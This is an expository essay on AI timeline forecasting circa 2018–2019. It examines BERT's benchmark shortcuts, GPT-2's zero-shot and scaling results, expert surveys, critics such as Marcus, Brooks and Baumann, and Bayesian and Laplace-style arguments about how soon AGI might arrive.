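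People who write wrong answers tend to leave clues in the wording, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each question. They trained simple classifiers to spot the machine-written endings, replaced the easily spotted ones with harder ones, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than guessing. Paid workers then checked the questions. People got 88% right, while the best models in the study got less than 60%. BERT came close to the human score within months, despite these efforts to remove shortcuts.

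Devlin and colleagues also tested why BERT did better. A version of the smaller BERT that could use only the words to the left scored 77.8 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for one that could use the words on both sides. Accuracy also rose with size, from 79.8% with a 3-layer network to 87.8% with a wider 24-layer one, on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. That test had only 3,600 labelled examples. A large network trained from scratch on so few would normally memorize them and do badly on new ones, but pretraining let the larger network do better.

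BERT's results weakened one of the main arguments for long timelines, that deep learning could not acquire everyday knowledge without labelled datasets that nobody had. They suggested that a network could learn much of what it needed from ordinary text, and then learn a particular task from a few thousand examples.

The SWAG score deserved more suspicion, because an observer at the end of 2018 could already know that language programs often scored well by using shortcuts, and Trichelair and colleagues had questioned whether progress on SWAG was real. From BERT, the observer could reasonably conclude that programs would master language tests faster than expected over the next few years, but could conclude little about AGI, since BERT needed separate training for every test and each test asked only for a short answer.

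### What BERT had learned from the test questions

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, May 2019) confirmed the suspicion by retraining BERT on SWAG questions with parts missing. With only the four endings and no caption describing the situation, BERT scored 74.8%, down from 86.7%. With the words in each ending also shuffled, it still scored 60.4%, while guessing would score 25%. Much of its success therefore came from telling human writing from machine writing. The language model that wrote SWAG's wrong endings had been too weak, and left traces that the simple classifiers missed but BERT could learn.

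Zellers and colleagues built a new test, HellaSwag, using a better language model to write the wrong endings and BERT itself to filter them. They also added passages from how-to articles. In one question, a wrong ending is that drivers should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% on the test and BERT scored 47.3%.

BERT's low score does not show how often it would fail on ordinary text, because Zellers and colleagues had used BERT to select the questions. But the questions were also hard for every other model they tried and easy for people, so the results do show that these models lacked a good deal of everyday knowledge.

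Zellers and colleagues also plotted several models' scores against the computation used to pretrain them, and extended the line. It reached human performance at about a billion hours on a fast consumer graphics chip, or more than 100,000 years. The chip sold for about $1,000, so doing that work in a year on 115,000 of them would have cost somewhat over $100 million, which the richest technology companies could easily afford. It was much less certain that the line would stay straight for that long. Zellers and colleagues pointed out that people seldom write down the most obvious facts, so even a huge amount of text might not contain enough of them.

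BERT had also learned shortcuts in tests of inference, where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were checking whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the standard training data, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, so a program that used it would rarely go wrong.

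McCoy and colleagues wrote 30,000 test questions, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer to half of them. On that half, BERT and three older models mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%. When the question swapped who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT got none right. On a sample of the questions, paid online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves, so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

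McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, increasing it by about 8%, and BERT did very well on new questions of the same types. It also improved on some types left out of the added examples, but on others it learned a new shortcut and got every question wrong. Other research suggested that BERT could already distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object. This evidence suggests that BERT had already learned much of the grammar it needed, but that the standard training examples rarely required it.

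The most dramatic result came from Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). They examined a test in which a model is given a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do. Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who designed the test, had written in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that it "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

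BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. But a version given only the two assumptions to choose between, without the argument, scored up to 71%. Words such as "not" hinted at the right answer. When only one of the assumptions contained "not", it was the right one 61% of the time. BERT had also learned subtler clues.

Niven and Kao removed these clues by adding a mirror image of every test question. They reversed the claim (Google *is* a harmful monopoly), so the other assumption became the right answer. Any word that pointed to the right answer in the original pointed to the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its median was 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the fine-tuned model, but it had only 1,210 training examples, and in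 5 of the 20 runs it failed to learn even those.

The three studies greatly weakened BERT's highest scores as evidence of common sense or reasoning. They weakened the evidence for pretraining less, because in each case BERT had learned the shortcuts from the labelled examples used for fine-tuning. None of them tested what a model could do without such examples.

### GPT-2's scores without training on the tests

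OpenAI tested GPT-2 this way. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and at least a few others had approved. They thought ordinary web pages contained many accidental demonstrations of useful tasks, such as a writer quoting a French sentence and then giving the English. A model that can translate will predict the English words better, so training to predict text should also reward learning to translate.

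To test this, Radford and colleagues left GPT-2's weights unchanged and wrote each task as text for the model to continue. For a summary, they followed an article with "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often write before a summary. For translation, they gave the model a few pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
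|---|---|---|
| Final word of a long passage | 63.2% | 59.2%, best earlier result |
| Missing noun in a children's book | 93.3% | 85.7%, best earlier result |
| Questions in a conversation about a text (F1) | 55 | 89, people |
| Translation from French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5, best system that learned without translated pairs |
| Translation from English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly higher, replacing each word using a dictionary |
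| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences from the article |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that search documents |

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much the output overlaps with a person's translation or summary.

GPT-2 did best on tasks similar to its training. It set records on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, though some of the earlier records belonged to models trained on only one or two million words. On the conversation test, it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers, but it often answered "who" questions by just picking a name from the text.

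The other results were poor by practical standards. The summaries often got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed, and scored barely higher than sentences chosen at random. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so GPT-2 did respond to the request for a summary. The factual questions were fairly hard to answer without looking anything up. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, tried 100 of them and said he got 14 right.

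GPT-2's translations were bad, but they surprised the researchers, who had removed non-English pages from the training data. A search found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, roughly a five-hundredth of the French usually used to train unsupervised translation systems.

Some test questions might have been in the training data, which would have inflated the scores. Radford and colleagues searched for runs of eight words that appeared in both the tests and the training data, and found that the overlap made little difference. On the test of predicting a passage's final word, for example, leaving out every passage with a match lowered the score from 63.2% to 62.9%.

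### Four sizes of the same model

OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2 on the same text. The smallest was the size of the original GPT, and the second smallest was the size of the larger BERT model.

| Weights | Final word of a passage | Missing name in a children's book | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 83.4% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 87.1% | 26.4 |
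| 762 million | 60.1% | 88.0% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 89.1% | 17.5 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 17.5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 17 or 18 equally likely words.

The method was the same throughout, so these gains came from size. The smallest model barely had some abilities. It answered less than 1% of the factual questions correctly, no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who", "what" or "where". The largest model answered about five times as many. Someone who had tested only the smallest model could easily have concluded that predicting text does not teach a network facts.

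OpenAI's results linked error to ability, which the earlier scaling curves had not done. As the error fell, several abilities improved together, although nobody had trained the models for them. Even the largest model did almost as badly on its own training text as on new text, so it still had more to learn from that training text. A larger model would very probably have predicted text even better.

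It was much harder to predict how far the abilities would go. Radford and colleagues described performance as rising by a constant amount with each doubling of model size, but on the test of final words the gain per doubling fell from about six percentage points between the two smallest models to about three between the two largest. There were also only four models to extrapolate from, covering a thirteenfold range of sizes. Radford and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's performance without task-specific training was "still far from use-able".

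### A step towards AGI, or a larger GPT?

Most people who discussed GPT-2 in 2019 were reacting to its writing rather than these scores. OpenAI had published a news story by GPT-2 about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns, which read like real journalism for several paragraphs. At first OpenAI released only the smallest model, saying that people might misuse the largest. That decision attracted a lot of press attention, but it also kept outsiders from properly testing the largest model until OpenAI released it in November.

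Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, argued that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence. He set out part of his reasoning in the post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*. On his account, the brain is largely a machine for predicting what it will sense next, and it forms concepts because they improve its predictions. Someone who hears chirping and has the concept of a bird can predict that a winged animal is nearby, and that shooting an arrow at it may stop the noise. Alexander argued that GPT-2 was also learning to predict, so it could pick up whatever concepts helped, as it had with translation. Its data and computing power would limit what it could learn, but it would not be restricted to any particular task.

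Alexander thought GPT-2's stories resembled dreams, which also drift from one thing to another while seeming to make sense. The blog (Roughly) Daily quoted his conclusion that a brain "running at 5% capacity" was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

His argument explained why training on text might produce general abilities, and the translation and summary results were consistent with it. It did not show that the process would continue to human level. The brain may well learn by prediction, but it also learns by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and the comparison doesn't show how much text would make up for the lack of that experience.

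Others noticed that the same samples made little sense. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin went through the unicorn story line by line. The animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and their discoverer names them "Ovid's Unicorn", supposedly after their distinctive horn. Readers who skim the story miss these mistakes, and Constantin thought that people who aren't concentrating often talk and write much the same way. Zellers and colleagues noted that the best published samples had taken up to 25 attempts.

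People who discussed forecasts drew fairly modest conclusions. In *How does OpenAI's language model affect our AI timeline*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong the day after the announcement, one commenter said that GPT-2 and AlphaStar had got surprisingly far with simple tricks and a lot of computing power, but were not reasoning about the consequences of actions. The commenter therefore did not expect AGI within a year, but thought the results made earlier dates more likely, because "one new weird trick" for reasoning might now be enough. In another thread, *Implications of GPT-2*, a participant imagined a stronger successor writing one side of a Turing test conversation, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Another participant could not see how GPT-2 brought machines any closer to passing a demanding version of the test.

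Many researchers saw GPT-2 mainly as a larger version of a known model. They were right about the method, since GPT-2 was GPT with a few small changes, more than ten times as many weights and far more training text. Some critics added that OpenAI had not shown that other designs would do worse with the same resources. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, granted that the model was strikingly fluent. But he compared it with much older networks that had also learned language by prediction, using a dataset 8 million times smaller, and thought the extra data had not given GPT-2 any real understanding.

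GPT-2 introduced no new idea, which was a good reason not to call it a scientific breakthrough but made the result more important for forecasting. If its new abilities had depended on a clever invention, the next ones might have had to wait for another invention. Since they came mostly from size and data, OpenAI or anyone else with enough money could immediately try training a larger model on more data.

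### How much should GPT-2 have changed a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2019 gives a 10% chance that existing methods could reach AGI with enough data and computing power. If those methods could, the forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and a 90% chance by 2060. If they couldn't, the chances are 2% and 45%. The forecaster's overall chance of AGI is then about 5% within ten years and 50% by 2060.

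Then they read about GPT-2 and decide that its results were three times as likely if existing methods could reach AGI as if they couldn't. Their probability that existing methods could reach AGI should rise from 10% to 25%. That almost doubles the chance of AGI within ten years, from 5% to 9%. The chance by 2060 rises from 50% to 56%, and the median moves only a few years earlier.

The factor of three is a judgement. It should be well above one, because most sceptics would not have predicted that a model trained on English web pages could start to translate French, or that several untaught abilities would improve together as models grew. A factor of ten would be hard to defend, because someone who thought language models only imitated the surface of text could have expected the fluency, the contradictions and the useless summaries. BERT warranted a smaller change on release, perhaps a factor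 of one and a half, because it had been trained for each test and earlier studies had shown how misleading such scores could be.

### The researchers' forecasts in late 2019

After both releases, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers' expectations, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at the two main conferences in 2018, and used 296 of the responses. Most people answered in September and October 2019, but because of a technical error, some had to answer again in March 2020.

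| 50% chance of | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High- or human-level machine intelligence, all respondents | 2058 | 2060 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 49 people asked both times | 2062 | 2076 |
| AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 |

The 2058 differs slightly from the 2061 that Grace and colleagues reported because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers in a new way.

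The overall forecast date hardly moved, although new respondents in 2019 were given a lower standard. They forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas the original definition covered every task. A lower standard should bring an earlier date, so either the researchers had become more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition. The 49 people who answered both surveys were given the original definition each time, and the date they forecast was 14 years later in the second survey, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

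Forecasts for particular tasks moved the other way. Researchers predicted earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, including doing well in a difficult mathematics competition for students (29 years earlier) and proving theorems worthy of a leading journal (12 years earlier). They did so even though the question was now stricter, counting a milestone only once someone had achieved it in public, rather than once it was feasible. Zhang and colleagues suggested that progress with transformers might explain the change for writing a bestseller, but they did not ask respondents for their reasons. Each milestone had only about 37 forecasts on average, so the size of the shifts is uncertain.

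Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner, but did not expect human-level AI any sooner. These forecasts would be consistent if respondents believed that writing was never the main obstacle, and that physical work or reliable reasoning would still take until 2060. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's forecasts for the milestones and for human-level AI, so there is little sign that people based one on the other. As in 2016, people asked for a date gave earlier forecasts than people asked for a probability, though this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

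Researchers may have taken BERT and GPT-2 into account even though the median forecast stayed stable. The imaginary forecaster's median moved by only a few years, and a change that small could go undetected in a survey of this size. A rise from 5% to 9% in the chance of AGI within ten years would also have barely changed the headline date.

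## How the limits were turned into forecasts

The surveys recorded when researchers expected AGI but seldom why. A few people did write down how they got from deep learning's weaknesses to a forecast. Put in full, the argument for a long wait has four premises:

1. Current systems lack some ability, such as common sense or learning from a few examples.
2. AGI needs that ability.
3. More data and computing power will not supply it.
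4. The new ideas that would supply it are decades away.

By the end of 2018, researchers had thoroughly documented the abilities that deep learning systems lacked. It was less certain that AGI needed all of these abilities. For example, it might not need resistance to adversarial examples. But even a perfect list of missing abilities would not show how long they would take to develop.

A forecast of several decades therefore depended on the claims about scaling and about how long new ideas take, which had the least evidence. The scaling experiments of 2017 had not found a point where errors stopped falling, and nobody knew how to estimate the time needed to find an unknown idea.

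### Marcus's ten concerns

The best-known list of weaknesses came from Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later criticised GPT-2. In January 2018 Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten concerns:

| Concern about deep learning | One of Marcus's illustrations |
|---|---|
| It needs a great deal of data | People can learn what a "schmister" is (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition |
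| What it learns transfers poorly | A program trained on Breakout failed when the paddle was at a different height |
| It has no natural way to represent hierarchy | Language models treated a sentence as a string of words, not as clauses inside clauses |
| It struggles with open-ended inference | Readers can work out a character's intentions from indirect dialogue |
| It is hard to see inside | Nobody can say what a given unit among millions is for |
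| It makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learning how towers of blocks fall had to start without Newton's laws |
| It does not separate cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together, but neither causes the other |
| It assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends predicted flu well at first, then missed the peak in 2013 |
| People cannot fully trust its answers | A lightly defaced stop sign passed for a speed limit sign |
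| It is hard to engineer with | A system that works on familiar data comes with no guarantee for new data |

Marcus thought that many of these problems had a common cause: networks fail on examples unlike those they trained on. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, but showed them only even numbers. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks never saw a 1 in the last place. They copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15, for example. Adding units or layers did not help. He argued that the same failure persisted in the much larger networks of 2017, and that AGI would therefore need other techniques as well. He particularly favoured combining deep learning with older programs that manipulate symbols according to rules.

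This is an argument that scaling won't be enough, but the evidence for it was thin. The experiment shows that a network can fit its examples without learning the rule behind them, but not what a network a million times larger would learn from far more varied examples. Marcus also listed common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had tried deep learning on them. Deep learning's lack of success on these questions was therefore partly due to a lack of attempts. Trinh and Le published their attempt five months later. Marcus also considered training on unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next frame of a film, and saw no progress there towards open-ended inference. GPT and BERT, which learned from unlabelled text, appeared later that year.

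Marcus gave no date for AGI. He wrote that "major progress might quickly follow" if researchers could build systems that set their own goals and reasoned more abstractly. Anyone who cited his ten concerns as grounds for expecting AGI to take decades had to add the claim that new ideas would come slowly.

### Shared doubts, dates from 2029 to 2200

Experts who mostly agreed about deep learning's limits still disagreed about when AGI would arrive. For *Architects of Intelligence* (November 2018), Martin Ford interviewed almost two dozen prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Few of them thought deep learning would reach humanlike intelligence on its own, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). Ford asked each for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered and five declined, according to an extract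 from the book's publisher, Packt. The earliest three guesses were 2029, 2036 and 2038, and the latest was 2200. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099.

Most of the guesses were anonymous, so readers cannot match each person's date with their view of deep learning. But a group that mostly doubted deep learning was sufficient gave dates up to 171 years apart. Their doubts about current methods cannot explain that range, which probably owes more to their guesses about how long the missing ideas would take.

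The guess of 2200 came from Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had doubted the promises about self-driving cars. On 1 January 2018 Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone first shows that it works. He published a long list of predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. These are some of the ones about AI:

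| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| General agreement on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | between 2023 and 2027 |
| A conversational program that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | in a laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 |
| An AI system with a continuous existence, at the level of a mouse | no earlier than 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | no earlier than 2048 |
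| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | not before 2050 |

Of the people discussed here, Brooks gave the most support to the claim that change takes decades. He had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years and had watched many demonstrations fail to become products. But his experience is mainly evidence about how long technologies take to spread, and discovering an idea can be much quicker. A household robot has to handle stairs and clutter and sell at a reasonable price, while a company can offer a new language model to anyone with an internet connection as soon as it is ready.

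Writing about his view of AGI in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks acknowledged, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." In May 2019, he said he wished he had given Ford 2300 rather than 2200 as the date for AGI. By then he was also arguing from self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, now expected them to take 30 to 50 years, according to a passage reproduced in *AGI is on the way, NOT!* (2020). Brooks considered driving much easier than AGI and concluded that AGI would come even later, which follows only if AGI must be able to drive.

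In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well and had been slightly too optimistic. He counted large language models as the "next big thing" he had predicted, because they were widely accepted as such in 2023, though he admitted he had not foreseen what it would be. That score is generous, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep neural networks. By August, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) had scored every prediction dated before 2030, some of them before they were due. Many were right about robots and cars, but none tested his date for AGI.

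### Irpan's dates and his reasons for changing them

Irpan's essay on the failures of deep reinforcement learning gave no date for AGI, although he had already made a forecast in 2015. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) presented that forecast and a new one in August 2020, and he revised his forecast again in 2024. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work.

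| | Made in 2015 | Made in 2020 | Made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI by | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% chance by | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% chance by | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Share of progress he expected from computing power | 50% | 65% | 80% |

These figures show how one well-informed critic reasoned, although the 2018 observer could not have read them. In 2015 Irpan felt that the models of the time lacked something needed for general intelligence, and he was not convinced that more computing power would supply it. He had no idea how anyone would build AGI, yet he gave a 40% chance that it would arrive in the five years between 2045 and 2050. He later called the shape of this forecast "absurdly skewed" and said that the years came from gut feeling.

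One of Irpan's reasons for the earlier dates in 2020 was that he had judged the difficulty of AGI by the research tools of 2015, although those tools were improving. Computer vision researchers, for example, used to design the features that a program looked for in an image by hand, until neural networks learned better ones. Irpan worked on robots, and other people kept improving the vision tools he used. Such gains multiply, so ten separate improvements of 26% make a system ten times better. The time needed to find a new idea in 2018 was therefore a poor guide to the time needed in 2030.

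He had also expected progress to stall because people could not label enough data. According to the curves Hestness and colleagues had published, an image classifier ten times as large would need about 56 times as many examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 then learned from unlabelled web text and could do more than he expected. This didn't solve the labelling problem for images or robots, and he thought language might be unusually well suited to learning from unlabelled data. Progress on transferring skills from one task to another had been slower than he expected. Since he had been surprised in both directions, he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.

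In 2024, Irpan considered two hypotheses. Either scaling would be enough for AGI, or it would reach its limits and researchers would need very different ideas, which would take a while to find. He had come to favour the first. He moved the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance seven years earlier, to 2028, but left the date for a 50% chance at 2045. His view of scaling mainly affected his near-term probability, while his estimates for the years around 2045 still depended on what would happen if scaling failed.

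He had also overestimated how many new ideas would be needed. In 2020 he guessed that giving GPT-3 anything like intentions would be much harder than it sounded. Fine-tuning on instructions and good responses, as in the first step of InstructGPT, later achieved much of this.

### Baumann's 1–2% and the replies

The clearest public argument that AGI was very unlikely in the near term was *Thoughts on short timelines*, published in late 2018 by Tobias Baumann, who writes about the long-term risks of AI. Baumann argued against the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. He defined AGI as the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can do, and put the chance at no more than 1–2%.

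His main argument was about the rate of progress rather than any particular weakness. He reasoned that if AGI were less than ten years away, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time. The last candidate he could think of was AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016, and he did not find even that exceptional. Progress might speed up later, but the performance of heavily funded technologies, such as cars and computers, usually improves smoothly. AI already had plenty of attention and money, and if talented researchers were the main constraint, more money would not help much.

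The argument depends on which results count as ground-breaking. Baumann's example was a program that plays many games well after training on only one, and nobody had built that. But he didn't mention OpenAI Five, Trinh and Le's language models or BERT, which all came out in 2018. BERT was itself an example of transfer. It was hard to tell at the time how important these results were, so the absence of obvious breakthroughs was weak evidence.

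He also rejected the idea that people who know nothing about the timing should say 10%. By the same reasoning they should give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a complete collapse of the financial system, and with enough such events at least one is almost certain to happen. With 22 independent events, the chance is 90%. This is a good objection to choosing 10% by default, but it is weaker if there are specific reasons to single out AGI. By 2018 there were some, including billions of dollars of investment and rapid growth in computing power. The first reply to the post made the point about computing power.

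Another commenter, Matthew, gave AGI at least a 20% chance by 2030 and at least 40% by 2040. He cited a paper from April 2019, so he was writing after the cut-off. By AGI he meant roughly human-level performance in nearly all precisely specified cognitive tasks, which is easier to achieve than what Baumann meant. Contrary to the case for a long wait, he thought that intelligence needed few special insights, because evolution had built it gradually, and that it grew with computing power. He offered to bet that within a decade machines would do well at high-school mathematics and write news stories that people could not tell from a journalist's.

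A third participant, Brian, replied that these bets did not address the disagreement. He thought the hard part of AGI was coordinating many separate skills, as a corporate executive does. He also said that a program that learned Atari games in about as many attempts as a person needs would be evidence for shorter timelines. EfficientZero came close to that in 2021.

Seven months after his first comment, Matthew wrote that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that 75 years or more was plausible. He had learned that scores on many tests had been rising steadily for years, and decided he had given too much weight to impressive results he had only just heard about. He had also read the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slow progress, and now preferred to define advanced AI by its effect on economic growth, so his dates changed partly because he was forecasting something different. He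 did not cite a new failure of deep learning.

Matthew wrote that Marcus's points about symbolic reasoning, causal reasoning and the need for data were fair but weaker than they looked, because old ideas in AI often become useful only once there is enough computing power and data. Researchers invented one important kind of language network in 1997, but it made little difference until they could train it on large datasets. If the missing ideas already existed in some form, making them useful might not take decades.

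### How much evidence would it take?

Suppose a forecaster starts with Matthew's 20% chance of AGI within ten years, reads about all the weaknesses of deep learning, and ends up at 1.5%, the middle of Baumann's range. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be:

odds after = odds before ÷ likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance of AGI within ten years divided by the chance that it takes longer. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI takes longer than ten years than if it arrives sooner. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a 1.5% chance is odds of 0.015/0.985, or about 0.0152. Lowering the chance from 20% to 1.5% therefore requires a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.0152, or about 16.

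The chance of finding these weaknesses in 2018 can't exceed 100%, even if AGI is far away. For a likelihood ratio of 16, the chance of finding them if AGI arrives by 2028 must therefore be at most about 6%. That is hard to believe, because systems ten years before AGI must still lack something, and they may lack a great deal if progress is fast.

Go provides an example on a smaller scale. Irpan recalled that Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, had predicted superhuman play was about ten years away only two years before AlphaGo achieved it. The programs Coulom knew were weak, but their weakness was a poor guide to when superhuman play would arrive. Such cases do not show how often pessimistic forecasts fail, because people retell stories of pessimists who were soon proved wrong and tend to forget the many who were right.

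A long list of weaknesses could still add up to strong evidence. Suppose each one is certain to appear if AGI is far away and has a 75% chance of appearing in systems ten years before AGI. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or about 1.3, and the ratios of independent weaknesses multiply:

| Independent weaknesses | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI within ten years, starting from 20% |
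|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 17.8 | 1.4% |

Marcus's ten weaknesses were not independent. If they had been, they would have been enough to justify Baumann's figure. Marcus himself argued that the need for data, the poor transfer, the trouble with inference and the ease of fooling a network largely came from a single problem. If so, finding one made the others likely, and solving the underlying problem might remove several at once. Two other weaknesses, that networks are hard to see inside and hard to engineer with, had little to do with when AGI would arrive.

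Marcus could reasonably reply that one deep flaw, unsolved for twenty years, is much stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.3. If systems ten years before AGI had only a 40% chance of still having the flaw, the ratio would be 2.5, and the forecast would fall from 20% to 9%. Counting other weaknesses, such as trouble with physical tasks, might bring the total ratio to 4 or 5 and the forecast to about 5%. Getting to 1.5% this way requires much more confidence about what systems look like ten years before AGI, and nobody had ever seen such systems. The forecaster would also have to count opposing evidence, such as the scaling curves.

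### Earlier booms and 63 years without AGI

A forecaster who began well below 20% would not need such strong evidence. The usual reason to begin lower was that people had been wrong about AGI before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In a 1973 report, the mathematician James Lighthill judged the field's results too brittle and narrow to be useful, and funding in Britain collapsed. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on programs that followed rules written by experts, and Japan's government began a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. Both had disappointed by the early 1990s. People call the slumps that followed these booms "AI winters".

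In both booms the sceptics were right that the methods of their time would not reach AGI, which lent some support to the same claim about deep learning. But two cases are a very small sample, and Marcus acknowledged that AI had vastly more practical uses in 2018 than in the 1970s. He worried that exaggerated promises might lead to disappointment and another AI winter, especially if self-driving cars failed. A winter could have delayed AGI, because research would slow down if funding ran out.

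Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out what forecasters could say about when AGI would arrive from the history alone, without any view of deep learning. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. His report came out after the cut-off, but anyone in 2018 could have done the basic calculation.

It starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time. Laplace's rule assumes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before any real results, so the chance in the first year is 1 in 2. After n failures, the chance in the next year is 1/(n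 + 2).

Davidson objected that nobody should have given AGI a 50% chance in 1956. He replaced this with a first-year chance of 1/X, which corresponds to one imaginary success in X attempts. After n failures, the formulas are:

chance next year = 1/(X + n)

chance within m years = m/(X + n + m − 1)

At the end of 2018 there had been 63 failures, counting 1956 itself. These are the results for different first-year chances:

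| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance from 2019 to 2028 | Year when the total chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 14% | 2082 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.8% | 2180 |
| 1 in 300 | 2.7% | 2380 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 3080 |

Davidson favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken, and used 1 in 300 as his central figure. Every row gives a median at least 60 years away. So a forecaster could have had long timelines in 2018 without knowing anything about adversarial examples or Atari.

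The near-term probability is much less certain. Counting attempts by calendar year ignores how much faster research was moving by 2018, with more researchers and far more computing power. Davidson also tried measuring attempts by growth in researchers' work and in computing power. With his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on researchers' work and 15% based on computing power. He combined these methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI was impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

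The 63 years without AGI had little effect on these figures. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, those years lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.28%. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mainly on an assumption that it was extremely hard to begin with. The failed AI booms add little further evidence, because the 63 years already include them.

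To go from 2.7% to 1.5%, someone would need evidence only about twice as likely if AGI was far away as if it was near, and deep learning's weaknesses could well have been that strong. Baumann's figure was therefore reasonable from that starting point. But most of the confidence would then have come from a guess about how hard AGI had looked in 1956, and someone who guessed 1 in 100 instead would have ended up at about 3% on the same evidence.

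## Which limits went away and which remained

The argument for long AGI timelines claimed that scaling would not produce the missing abilities and that the ideas needed to produce them were decades away. Nobody could test either claim in 2018, but what has happened to each limit since then is evidence about both.

Researchers removed some limits mainly by scaling and others by combining scaling with new methods. They worked around others, and some remain.

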